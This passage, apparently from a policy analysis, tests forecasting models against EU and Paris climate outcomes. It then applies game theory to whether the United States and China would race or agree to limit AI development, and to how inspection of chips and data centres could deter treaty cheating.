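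There is also a theoretical reason to expect the average to work. *Predicting Paris* (Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2016) cites Achen for the point that the average approximates a version of the Nash bargaining solution, a standard result in game theory. The Nash solution is the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains compared with having no deal. The product is zero if any party gains nothing, so the solution favours compromises that leave everyone better off. This plausibly describes the EU, whose members usually want a decision and have to keep working together. Gerald Schneider and colleagues later reduced the mean error on the 162 issues to 19.5 with a version of the Nash solution that accounts for salience.

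Bueno de Mesquita's main reply is that the EU is too cooperative to be a fair test. His models are meant for negotiations in which the parties can coerce each other, and he expects them to do worse where the same parties meet repeatedly and trade votes across issues. On 125 of the 162 issues, the EU already had a policy to fall back on if talks failed. He argues that the other 37 were more likely to involve real pressure. On those, the new model's mean error was 16.9, against 19.4 for the average.

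It is reasonable to test a model of coercion on cases that might involve coercion, and he chose the 37 issues by a rule that didn't depend on how well the model did. But the outcomes were already known when he ran the test, and the new model's advantage depends on how error is measured. The mean gives a lot of weight to a few large misses. The simple weighted median had the lowest median error (the middle error when all are ranked by size) on these issues, at 5.0 against 8.2 for the new model.

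On the nine issues with resolve scores, the new model beat the average, 8.9 points to 11.8. This is encouraging, but nine issues are very few. The standard error of each mean, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of issues, is 8.1/3 = 2.7 points for the new model and 9.8/3 = 3.3 points for the average, so a gap of 2.9 points could easily be luck. In *Racing Horses*, Brandt, Freeman and Schrodt ask how to rank two forecasting models whose confidence intervals overlap, as they do here.

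The result also depends almost entirely on the resolve scores. When Bueno de Mesquita replaced them with 50 for every member, the new model's mean error on the same nine issues rose from 8.9 to 22.2, almost twice the error of the average. He concludes that the missing scores handicapped the model on the 162 issues, which is probably true, so an analyst who can't tell how willing China is to compromise on AI may do better using the average.

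### Forecasts about treaties

Several of the successes credited to Bueno de Mesquita concern treaties. Science News reports his claim that he predicted France would narrowly approve the EU's Maastricht Treaty, as its voters did in 1992. At a 2009 Carnegie Council talk, *The Predictioneers Game*, the host credited him with foreseeing exactly how the parties would implement the 1998 Good Friday Agreement in Northern Ireland. These cases are interesting because they concern ratification and implementation rather than the wording of a text. But a list of successes can't establish an accuracy rate, because it leaves out the failures.

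Bueno de Mesquita's forecasts about climate agreements are easier to check. In *The Predictioneer's Game*, which he finished writing in late summer 2008, he predicted that the Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009 would fail. It did, and he says that most people expected otherwise at the time. Frans Stokman, a Dutch sociologist, also predicted the failure, using a model in which states trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another. He correctly named the two issues that would block a comprehensive deal: whether to extend the Kyoto Protocol, and whether developing countries would have to make verifiable emission cuts. Stokman's forecast is more impressive because it was more specific, whereas someone who expects every ambitious summit to fail would also have predicted that Copenhagen would.

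Sprinz and colleagues compared forecasts from two models and a survey of specialists for the Paris climate summit of December 2015. They divided the negotiations into 13 issues, such as the amount of climate finance and the legal form of emission targets, and put the possible outcomes of each on a scale from 0 to 100. They scored 16 countries and groups of countries as inputs to Bueno de Mesquita's new model and Stokman's Exchange Model. In September they asked 104 climate specialists to predict each outcome, and 38 replied. They published their forecasts before the summit's final round.

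The table below adds one forecast that was not in the contest, made by applying the rule "always answer 50" to the outcomes that Sprinz and colleagues recorded.

| Forecast | Mean error | Issues within 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 38 specialists | 14.9 | 6 of 13 |
| Exchange Model, trades only between related issues | 18.6 | 2 of 13 |
| Always answer 50 | 18.8 | 4 of 13 |
| Bueno de Mesquita's new model | 19.5 | 4 of 13 |
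| Individual specialists | 20.8 | 1 of 13 |
| Exchange Model, trades between all issues | 24.4 | 0 of 13 |

As Tetlock suspected, the new model was slightly more accurate than a typical specialist but less accurate than the specialists' average. Individual specialists erred in both directions, so averaging largely cancelled out their errors. The average was more accurate than the new model on nine of the 13 issues and less accurate on four, but with so few issues that difference isn't statistically significant.

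More troublingly, always answering 50 did marginally better than the model, even though that rule uses no information about climate politics and the model had scores for 16 actors on their positions, salience, influence and flexibility. The rule was somewhat lucky, because three of the outcomes were exactly 50. Still, negotiators often end up somewhere in the middle, and a useful model should be able to beat a rule that assumes they always do.

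Sprinz and colleagues repeat the claim that the new model and its predecessors are right over 90% of the time, but the Paris results also show how much that figure depends on the definition of accuracy. The new model was right on 31% of the Paris issues if "right" means within 10 points, and on 85% if it means within 30 points.

There are two reasons to treat these errors as approximate. Sprinz and colleagues revised some inputs after the summit to make the models comparable, although they say this changed the predictions only slightly. They also added two issues that Bueno de Mesquita had left out of his original forecast because the data were incomplete. Without those two issues, his model's mean error falls to 18.0, but the specialists' average falls to 11.6 and "always answer 50" to 15.9.

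The other reason is that people disagreed about what the Paris summit had decided. Sprinz and colleagues asked 12 independent experts to score the outcomes, and six did. Their scores differed by more than 20 points on eight of the 13 issues, more than the new model's average error. The researchers then scored the texts themselves. A member of one large negotiating team told them that diplomats spent much of a follow-up conference in May 2016 working out what they had agreed to. Governments that disagree about AI will have the same incentive to sign vague language, and forecasters will have the same trouble deciding who was right.

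Even a perfect forecast of a treaty's text does not predict which states will join and stay. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their emissions. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Canada withdrew just before the end of the first compliance period (2008–2012).

### Applying the record to arms control

None of these tests concerns whether states joined or complied with an arms treaty. The 18 questions from the CIA include what the Philippines would do about American military bases and how fully France would take part in the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme. Both concern security, but not whether a state would accept limits on its own weapons. The question closest to joining a treaty is whether the two Koreas would be admitted to the United Nations, but joining the UN is a much smaller sacrifice for a state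 than giving up a weapon.

Some decisions in the EU data required unanimity, as in arms control. On 40 such issues, the new model and the weighted average both had a mean error of 16.3, compared with 28.8 for the original model. Bueno de Mesquita reports that Schneider and colleagues achieved 14.5 on nearly the same set. For consensus talks, such as those on autonomous weapons in the CCW, this is a weak reason to prefer the average or a Nash solution to the original model. EU members that fail to agree still share a market and a court, whereas a military power that blocks a CCW text keeps its weapons, which may be what it wanted.

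Bueno de Mesquita defends his models by arguing that they do worse when the same parties meet year after year and can trade favours. If so, they should also do worse in the CCW, where the same governments have negotiated for a long time. They might be better suited to talks between the United States and China on limiting AI training, since each side can threaten the other with export controls or a faster race. But those two governments also deal with each other constantly on trade and Taiwan, so they too can exchange concessions across issues.

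Membership of arms treaties also tends to change slowly, so the rule "nobody changes" is hard to beat, as it was for the test ban. Bueno de Mesquita tested his new model against a rule of this kind on a different question, how democratic about 100 countries would become. Using only data from 1980, he ran the model forward to 2008 and compared it with the assumption that every country would keep its 1980 score. On a 100-point scale, the mean errors were:

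| Period | New model | "No change" |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–1990 | 16 | 8 |
| 1991–2000 | 20 | 26 |
| 2001–2008 | 19 | 29 |

He concludes that the model predicted changes before they happened, and that events caught up with its predictions around 1990, when the Cold War ended. He may be right, but he ran the test decades later, when he knew that many countries had become more democratic. Even on his reading, a government that relied on the model in 1981 would have had to wait about ten years for it to become more useful than assuming no change. Few governments would wait that long for a forecast about AI to prove accurate.

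The best human comparison for a bargaining model would be a large number of dated forecasts about the same agreement. The office that oversees American intelligence has sponsored tournaments that collected hundreds of thousands of predictions about world events, as Friedman and Zeckhauser describe. These tournaments ask for numerical probabilities on questions with definite answers, so they could be used to forecast whether China will ratify a given treaty by a given date. The Paris contest suggests a cheaper version, in which an analyst could ask a few dozen specialists for the probability that each state will sign, average their answers, and use the result as the baseline that a bargaining model has to beat.

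A model may be worth running even if it doesn't beat that average. Feder valued the CIA's model partly because analysts could change an input, such as how much a government cared about an issue, and see how the predicted outcome changed. A diplomat deciding whom to lobby needs that kind of answer, which an average of probabilities doesn't provide. But such answers are harder to check than ordinary forecasts, because the diplomat never learns how the governments that weren't lobbied would have responded to the same pressure.

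## Game models of the choice between racing and agreeing

Bargaining models predict the terms of a deal, but a government also has to decide whether it wants one. The United States will probably want to keep training more powerful AI systems if China does, but it may or may not want to stop if China stops. Game theory analyses choices like this, where each player's best move depends on what the other does.

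In most game models of AI, two players, usually the United States and China, choose between racing and holding back. Researchers reach different conclusions about whether racing is rational, mainly because they assume different payoffs.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Suppose each of two governments ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The table shows the rankings in two games.

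| Outcome for a government | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|
| It races while its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back while its rival races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the research organisation RAND in 1950, a government does better by racing, whether or not its rival races. Racing gives it a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. So both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. A promise to hold back changes nothing, because each government would break it even if it were sure the other would keep its own. An agreement can work only if it changes the payoffs, for instance by making cheating easy to detect and penalising it.

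The trust game, also called a stag hunt or coordination game, differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that each government prefers both sides holding back to racing alone. A government therefore wants to hold back if it is confident that its rival will, but it still fears being the only one to do so. Both sides holding back and both sides racing are each a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. An agreement could last without any punishment for cheating, as long as each side trusts the other to comply.

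So whether an agreement is possible depends on whether a government would rather race alone or share the restraint.

### The model of Roussel and colleagues

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, derive this preference from five quantities. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all economically relevant fields. It is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence.

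Each of two states either races or pauses. The quantities are:

- The capability gap (Δ) is the leading state's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 if the states are equal.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0, if the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- The cost of lost control (C) is the harm to everyone if a superintelligence escapes human control. The unit is the value of winning safely, so a C of 2 means that the harm is twice as large as the prize.
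- Uncertainty (σ) determines how much a lead matters. The smaller σ is, the more surely the more capable state wins.
- The safety level (s) is the probability that the winner keeps control of its AI. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races.

A state's expected utility is then:

P_win × [s_own − (1 − s_own)C] + P_lose × [s_rival(1 − W) − (1 − s_rival)C]

If the state wins, it either keeps control and gets 1 or loses control and suffers C. If its rival wins, the state either gets the loser's share, 1 − W, or suffers C because the rival lost control.

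When both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50% if they are equally capable. Racing against a rival that pauses improves a state's chances, because safety work slows development. The improvement depends on B, which is (1 − s)/σ. If σ is 0.1, B is 1.5, and racing alone against an equal raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%, leaving its rival with 18%.

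With W at 1, the formula gives these payoffs for equally capable states:

| Outcome for a state | C = 1 | C = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| It races while its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both race | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| It pauses while its rival races | 0.06 | −0.06 |

C is how bad the states think it would be to lose control. Raising C from 1 to 2, with nothing else changed, turns their prisoner's dilemma into a trust game.

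Roussel and colleagues derive two thresholds for the leading state. It pauses if its rival pauses when:

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P_lose − 1

It pauses even if its rival races when:

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × P_lose − 1

P_lose here is the leader's chance of losing when both make the same choice. The trailing state's thresholds have the same form, with the leader's chance of winning in place of P_lose. For equally capable states with σ at 0.1, the calculation is:

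Matching a pause: (1/0.15) × (1 − e^(−1.5)) × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 1.59

Pausing alone: (0.85/0.15) × (e^1.5 − 1) × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 8.9

A state will match its rival's pause if C exceeds about 1.59, but will pause alone only if C exceeds about 8.9. If σ is 0.2, these thresholds fall to about 0.76 and 2.2, because racing alone then raises the chance of winning only to 68%.

### Four situations

Roussel and colleagues combine the two states' thresholds into four situations, three of which can arise between equals. With σ at 0.1, the situation is Preemption if C is below 1.59, and both states race. If C is between 1.59 and 8.9, the situation is Trust, and the states may both pause or both race. If C is above 8.9, the situation is Safe Harmony, and each state pauses whatever the other does.

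Subversion requires a capability gap. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice (Δ is 0.2 and σ is 0.1). When C is between about 1.35 and 3.6, the leader pauses, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely, while the trailing state races to overtake it. Above 3.6 both pause. There is no trust game at this gap, because the leader no longer needs reassurance. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a related model in which a trailing state waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology if it is not very capable or if the rivalry is only moderately hostile. Subversion may therefore need a trailing state that is both capable and hostile.

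The model gives both states the same C, but agreement is harder when their values differ. Suppose the United States and China are equally capable, but C is 2 for the United States and 1 for China. China, the less worried government, races whatever the United States does. The United States would match a pause but won't pause alone, so China's choice leads it to race too.

### How far to trust the thresholds

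C has never been measured. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the Bletchley Park summit. They may be right, but none of this evidence gives a value of C to compare with 1.59. With W at 1, subordination to the rival has a value of 0 and supremacy a value of 1, so a C of 1.59 means that the loss from subordination to losing control is 1.59 times as large as the gain from subordination to supremacy. Chinese leaders seem very unlikely to say how they weigh these outcomes, and even less likely to say so honestly.

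The 15% risk from racing is also a modeling choice. Roussel and colleagues write that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, and they use 15% to include other catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of control. With 5%, the threshold for matching a pause rises from 1.59 to about 2.9, while the threshold for pausing alone falls from 8.9 to about 5.2. The second threshold falls even though the danger is smaller because the model uses s for both the risk a state runs and the speed it gains, so a state that takes less risk also gets less of a head start.

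A bigger problem is that the two states' chances of winning add up to 1 even when both pause, so one of them still develops superintelligence. The model's mutual pause is therefore a slow race with no accidents, which each of two equal states values at 0.5. Under an actual moratorium nobody would build superintelligence, and a government might value that much more or much less. If it values a world without superintelligence at 0.3, it pauses when the other state does only if C exceeds about 3.2. If it values that world at 0.7, it pauses when the other does even if losing control does no harm beyond the loss of the prize. This valuation matters at least as much as σ, but the model has no separate term for it.

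For the same reason, the equations don't support the paper's conclusion that uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible encourages states to pause. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as this uncertainty, but in their formula someone always wins, whatever σ is. They have instead shown that states are more willing to pause when a lead is less decisive.

The states also choose only once, and neither can pretend to pause while racing in secret. Because the model leaves out cheating, it can't show how confident a state has to be in its rival, but the payoffs in the table allow a rough calculation. When C is 2, pausing is the better choice only if a state thinks its rival is at least 79% likely to pause, and when C is 5 that threshold falls to 20%. Agreement becomes possible when C reaches 1.59, but just above that value a state would still want to be almost certain that its rival will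 pause.

### Two models from RAND

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use fewer quantities. Their game concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Two identical countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first is x, which is below 50%. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if:

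(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If a country's gain from accelerating alone, before counting the cost, is smaller than c, the countries are in a trust game. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16, so mutual restraint is stable whenever c is above 16.

No country in this game holds back alone, however large c is. If its rival accelerates, a country bears c anyway, so it may as well accelerate too and improve its chance of being first. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses and still wins avoids the catastrophe, so it will pause alone if C is high enough. The RAND result depends on assuming that one reckless project is exactly as dangerous as two. Two are presumably more dangerous, and Abraham and colleagues say that changing this assumption would change the game.

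They also let the race run over many rounds. In each round there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive, in which case the countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI. Let G be a country's return when both keep to the baseline, and H its return from accelerating alone. If each country sticks to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when:

[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < G − H

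Suppose c is 20, which makes the one-round version of the example a trust game, and p is 0.9. The left side is then (0.1/0.9) × (16 − 20), or about −0.44. If accelerating alone earns a country more than 0.44 extra per round, restraint breaks down even though both countries fear AGI enough to hold back in the one-round game. This is a concern because AI companies make money by releasing better models sooner. The threat of retaliation can make restraint easier to sustain, but a country can only retaliate against cheating it detects.

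Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, lets the United States and China sabotage each other and gets a gloomier result. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. Root then adds "wonder weapons" from possible AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse and misaligned AI. The earlier versions of the model are pessimistic because they leave out this shared danger, which is the main reason anyone proposes an agreement.

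*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, replies that the threat isn't credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. If that is right, an analyst should be wary of any model that assigns sabotage a high payoff.

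### What rivals know, and when they can respond

How much each side knows about the other also affects the race. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model states competing to deploy a military technology that could cause a disaster for everyone. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning. They assume that making a system safer reduces its performance, so a state can win by giving up a little safety if a small lead is decisive. Roussel and colleagues' thresholds fit this result, since the C needed to match a pause is about twice as high with σ at 0.1 as with σ at 0.2.

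Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that revealing rivals' capabilities makes states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but gives them more reason to cut corners on safety if they discover they are close. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that uncertainty about who is ahead, and by how much, would make a moratorium easier. That is plausible for the United States and China if they are nearly level, but could be wrong if one is well ahead.

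Secrecy about what a rival is doing now, by contrast, seems to hurt. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing down until safety research catches up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would do this without government intervention. In their model, either firm can speed up or slow down at any time. The safe level of capability rises at a steady speed g as safety research advances, and disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is above that level.

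Their result depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race from the safe level. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the firms respond only to the current state of the race, then:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing from the safe level is not.
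- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

When α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In one example the hazard is 0.9, which is between the cutoffs, so both equilibria exist. If its rival always races, a leading firm earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing immediately. It therefore races, but gains only about 1.5% by doing so.

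The game is thus still a trust game when players can adjust to each other over time. Restraint also becomes less drastic, because firms can pace themselves and keep developing as fast as safety improves. Pacing is harder to sustain if a firm can conceal its best models for a while before releasing them, because it can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly finds that when the risk is high and firms can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, with each waiting for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. But the firms in their model care only about profits, and governments might care more about a disaster that killed their citizens, which would make pacing easier.

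### Aschenbrenner's case against restraint

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that an arms control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable. In his view, governments that take AGI seriously enough to fear it will also realise that economic and military dominance is at stake. If a state that falls months behind might never catch up, the temptation to break the agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond, known as breakout, is too great. He adds that climate treaties have a poor record even though climate change is a far easier problem.

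Hunter Ash, a commentator who doubts the case for AI safety measures, defends a similar view by contrasting AGI with nuclear weapons. Ash argues that a country can build nuclear weapons, keep a promise not to use them, and still be able to retaliate. But those who fear AGI think building it is the same act as using it, so a country that keeps a promise not to build it has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that the logic of deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%.

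A philosophy teacher replies to both in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Let V be the value of winning with an AI that stays under control, D the harm from a catastrophe and q the chance that the winner loses control, with the present situation counted as 0. Building alone is then worth (1 − q)V − qD. A state prefers that nobody builds when this is negative, which happens when:

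q > V/(V + D)

If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the risk of catastrophe, q, has to exceed 50% for a state to hold back when its rival does, as Ash says. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, q only has to exceed 10%. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect these thresholds, because a state can't lose if its rival holds back. With the 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues assume, the harm from catastrophe, D, has to be more than about 5.7 times the value of winning, V. Their threshold of 1.59 seems much lower mainly because they measure that harm relative to the loser's position. Measured relative to the value of a shared pause, their threshold is about 4.2.

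This is a good reply to the claim that racing is always tempting, but it doesn't fully answer Aschenbrenner, who also mentions the fear that others will break out. In a trust game, that fear alone is enough to make both sides race. So he may be right that agreements would be unstable, even if the race isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Whether he is right depends largely on how soon each side could detect a breakout.

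The result also depends on whose payoffs the model uses. One reader of the post pointed out that superintelligence could let a leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age, so the leader might value winning far more than the country does. The post's author doubts that government leaders think this way but allows that the heads of AI companies might.

Other replies question how much a state would gain by winning. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power. In Roussel and colleagues' model, this means a lower W. Reducing W from 1 to 0.7, with σ at 0.1, cuts the threshold for matching a pause from 1.59 to about 0.81. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that superintelligence would give a decisive military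 advantage but argue that this also makes racing more dangerous, because it increases the risk of war between great powers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) explains this risk by pointing out that states have often gone to war when they feared a rival was about to overtake them. By contrast, Sarah Kreps argues in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable.

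The United States and China are racing, which may seem to be the strongest evidence for Aschenbrenner, but this doesn't reveal which game they are in. Standard investment theory predicts that investors will wait when a technology is very uncertain, yet both countries are accelerating while acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, explains this as a race to get there first. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita (not Bruce, of the bargaining models), Dziuda and Polborn (2026), finds that firms in a large enough market race even when reaching AGI has negative expected value. Both papers show that racing can be individually rational and collectively terrible. But two governments in a trust game would also race if they distrusted each other, and so would two governments that thought the danger was small.

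### Conditions for an agreement

These models predict the conditions under which an agreement could hold. In most of them, restraint is easier when the shared danger is larger, the prize for winning is smaller and a lead is less decisive. Forecasting China's behavior this way would require China's own values for C, W and the other parameters, and small errors would matter. For example, two equal states face a prisoner's dilemma if C is 1.5 but a trust game if it is 1.7.

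Even with perfect estimates, the model couldn't predict which states would sign or when. In a trust game, it allows two outcomes but doesn't determine which occurs. If C is 2, the model is equally consistent with the two governments agreeing next year or racing until one builds superintelligence. Failure to agree therefore wouldn't refute the claim that they are in a trust game, which makes the claim hard to test.

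The models also predict whether states will hold back, which can differ from whether they will sign an agreement. States in Safe Harmony would pause without a treaty, as the United States has refrained from nuclear tests without ratifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government might sign and then cheat. Signing matters most in the trust game, where it could give each side enough confidence to hold back. None of these games includes domestic politics, which could still block ratification.

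## Game models of compliance and cheating

A government that signs an agreement to limit AI development may still cheat in secret. Researchers use models of compliance to work out how good inspection has to be to deter cheating.

### The detection threshold

Suppose a state gains G if it cheats and nobody notices, and loses L if inspectors catch it, both compared with keeping the agreement. If p is the chance of detection, cheating is worth:

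(1 − p)G − pL

The state does better by complying when p > G/(G + L). If G is 4 and L is 6, the threshold is 40%. If a new AI technique doubles G to 8, the threshold rises to about 57%, so inspections that used to deter the state may no longer do so.

Inspectors can also accuse a state that has done nothing wrong. Let f be the chance of this, and suppose the state then pays the full penalty. Complying is now worth −fL instead of 0, and the condition becomes:

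p > (G + fL)/(G + L)

With G at 4, L at 6 and f at 10%, the threshold rises from 40% to 46%. Stricter inspection usually produces more accusations, both true and false, and here each extra percentage point of false accusations offsets a 0.6-point gain in detection.

False accusations also make governments slower to act on true ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is cheating, and inspectors catch 60% of cheating states but wrongly accuse 10% of compliant ones. In 1,000 such cases, they would make 30 correct accusations and 95 false ones. Only 24% of accusations would be right, and few governments would restart an arms race on those odds.

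Delay between the breach and the response has a similar effect, because the cheater keeps some of what it gained in the meantime. If it keeps K, the threshold is G/(G + L − K), so a K of 2 raises the threshold from 40% to 50%. If K is larger than L, even certain detection won't deter the state. K could be large for AI because a state that hands over an illegally trained model may have kept a copy, whereas a state that dismantles an illegal missile no longer has it.

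### Why states refuse inspections

These thresholds make it look as if enough inspection could rescue any agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, show when that is true. In their model, one state might arm in secret, and its rival offers concessions in return for restraint. The first state resists the temptation when:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλD − k

- λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and k is what the attempt costs.
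- τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded.
- S is the most the rival can offer as a reward, which is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war.
- D is the value of having the new weapons, compared with being punished.
- δ is the weight the state gives to the next period relative to this one.

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. The state loses the reward if the rival detects the attempt. It also loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because everyone can then see the new weapons.

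If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two states could always raise τ enough to make a deal, no matter how tempting the weapon was. With perfect monitoring, a cheater would face the same response it would have faced without a deal, so its rival would risk nothing by signing.

Inspections that detect cheating can also expose a state's military weaknesses. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it. Inspection must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the agreement. For example, if deterrence requires a 60% chance of detection, but inspections with more than a 50% chance expose the inspected state to attack, no agreement is possible.

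Coe and Vaynman find a conflict between monitoring and security in three periods. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed inspectors because it thought the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany remained weak. The powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside, and accepted inspections only when they thought the security risk was low.

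The explanation covers the arms races of these three periods, which account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq is a less clear case than it looks, because it planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it another reason to keep inspectors out. The model also leaves out false accusations, even though the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because of one.

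### Technologies with civilian uses

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make this conflict worst. They grade 24 military technologies on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and on how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use each one. Inspectors need more access to detect cheating when the uses look alike, and the same access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

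| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: deals with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, most space technology: almost no deals |

The bottom right corner is called the "dead zone". A technology can also become easier to control. A proposed freeze on ballistic missiles failed in 1964, largely because military and civilian rockets were too similar. By the 1970s, military missiles stood in underground silos at isolated sites and looked nothing like the rockets on civilian launch pads. The superpowers then agreed to limits.

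The pattern is striking, but Vaynman and Volpe presumably knew which technologies states had agreed to limit when they graded the technologies. The pattern also isn't independent support for the argument about Iraq and the interwar powers, since Vaynman is an author of both papers.

### Chips, data centres and software

Vaynman and Volpe excluded components such as microprocessors from their data, so their categories apply to AI only by analogy. Software seems to belong in the dead zone. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg 2026) points out that the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could see.

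They conclude that computing power can't be inspected or capped either, which is less convincing, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. But inspectors can't tell from a count whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. To find out, they would need access to data centres, where they might also see unreleased models, customers' data and military work. In this respect AI is harder to inspect than nuclear technology, which states usually keep separate from other activities.

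Most proposals start with the hardware. Under Plan A, a 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would declare their computing power, inspectors would count chips, and training would take place only in audited data centres. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes giving each AI chip a second processor that could report whether the chip had followed the rules or stop it from breaking them. In principle, this processor could confirm compliance without showing inspectors the model.

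But each state would then have to trust that the device contained no hidden way for its rival to spy on the chip or turn it off. Aarne and Petrie mention the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. One of their solutions is for each bloc to build its own processor and for the chip to lock unless the two agree.

They also suggest that testers examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a state tampers with n devices, the chance that at least one ends up in the sample is 1 − 0.999^n:

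| Devices tampered with | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 511 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

If testers always recognise a tampered device, sampling alone would deter the state with the 40% threshold from tampering with 511 or more devices. That might be enough to prevent a large secret training run, but it would do almost nothing to enforce Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 unmonitored high-end chips. It also would not protect against theft, because a single compromised device may be enough to steal a powerful model. Aarne and Petrie therefore add oversight of chip factories, a registry that tracks chips after they leave the factory, and searches by national intelligence agencies.

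### A pause that gets harder to enforce

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two states could sustain a pause like the one in Plan A. One state leads and the other is six months behind. They move in this order:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race.
2. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring.
3. Each state decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or to keep advancing in secret.
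4. If only one cheats, inspectors may find out. Findings come at random, at an average rate of m per month, and are never false.
5. If a finding comes in time, the other state decides whether to restart its own programme or keep waiting.

In the main example, each state gets the following payoffs before paying for monitoring:

| Outcome for a state | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances and its rival never responds | 3.2 |
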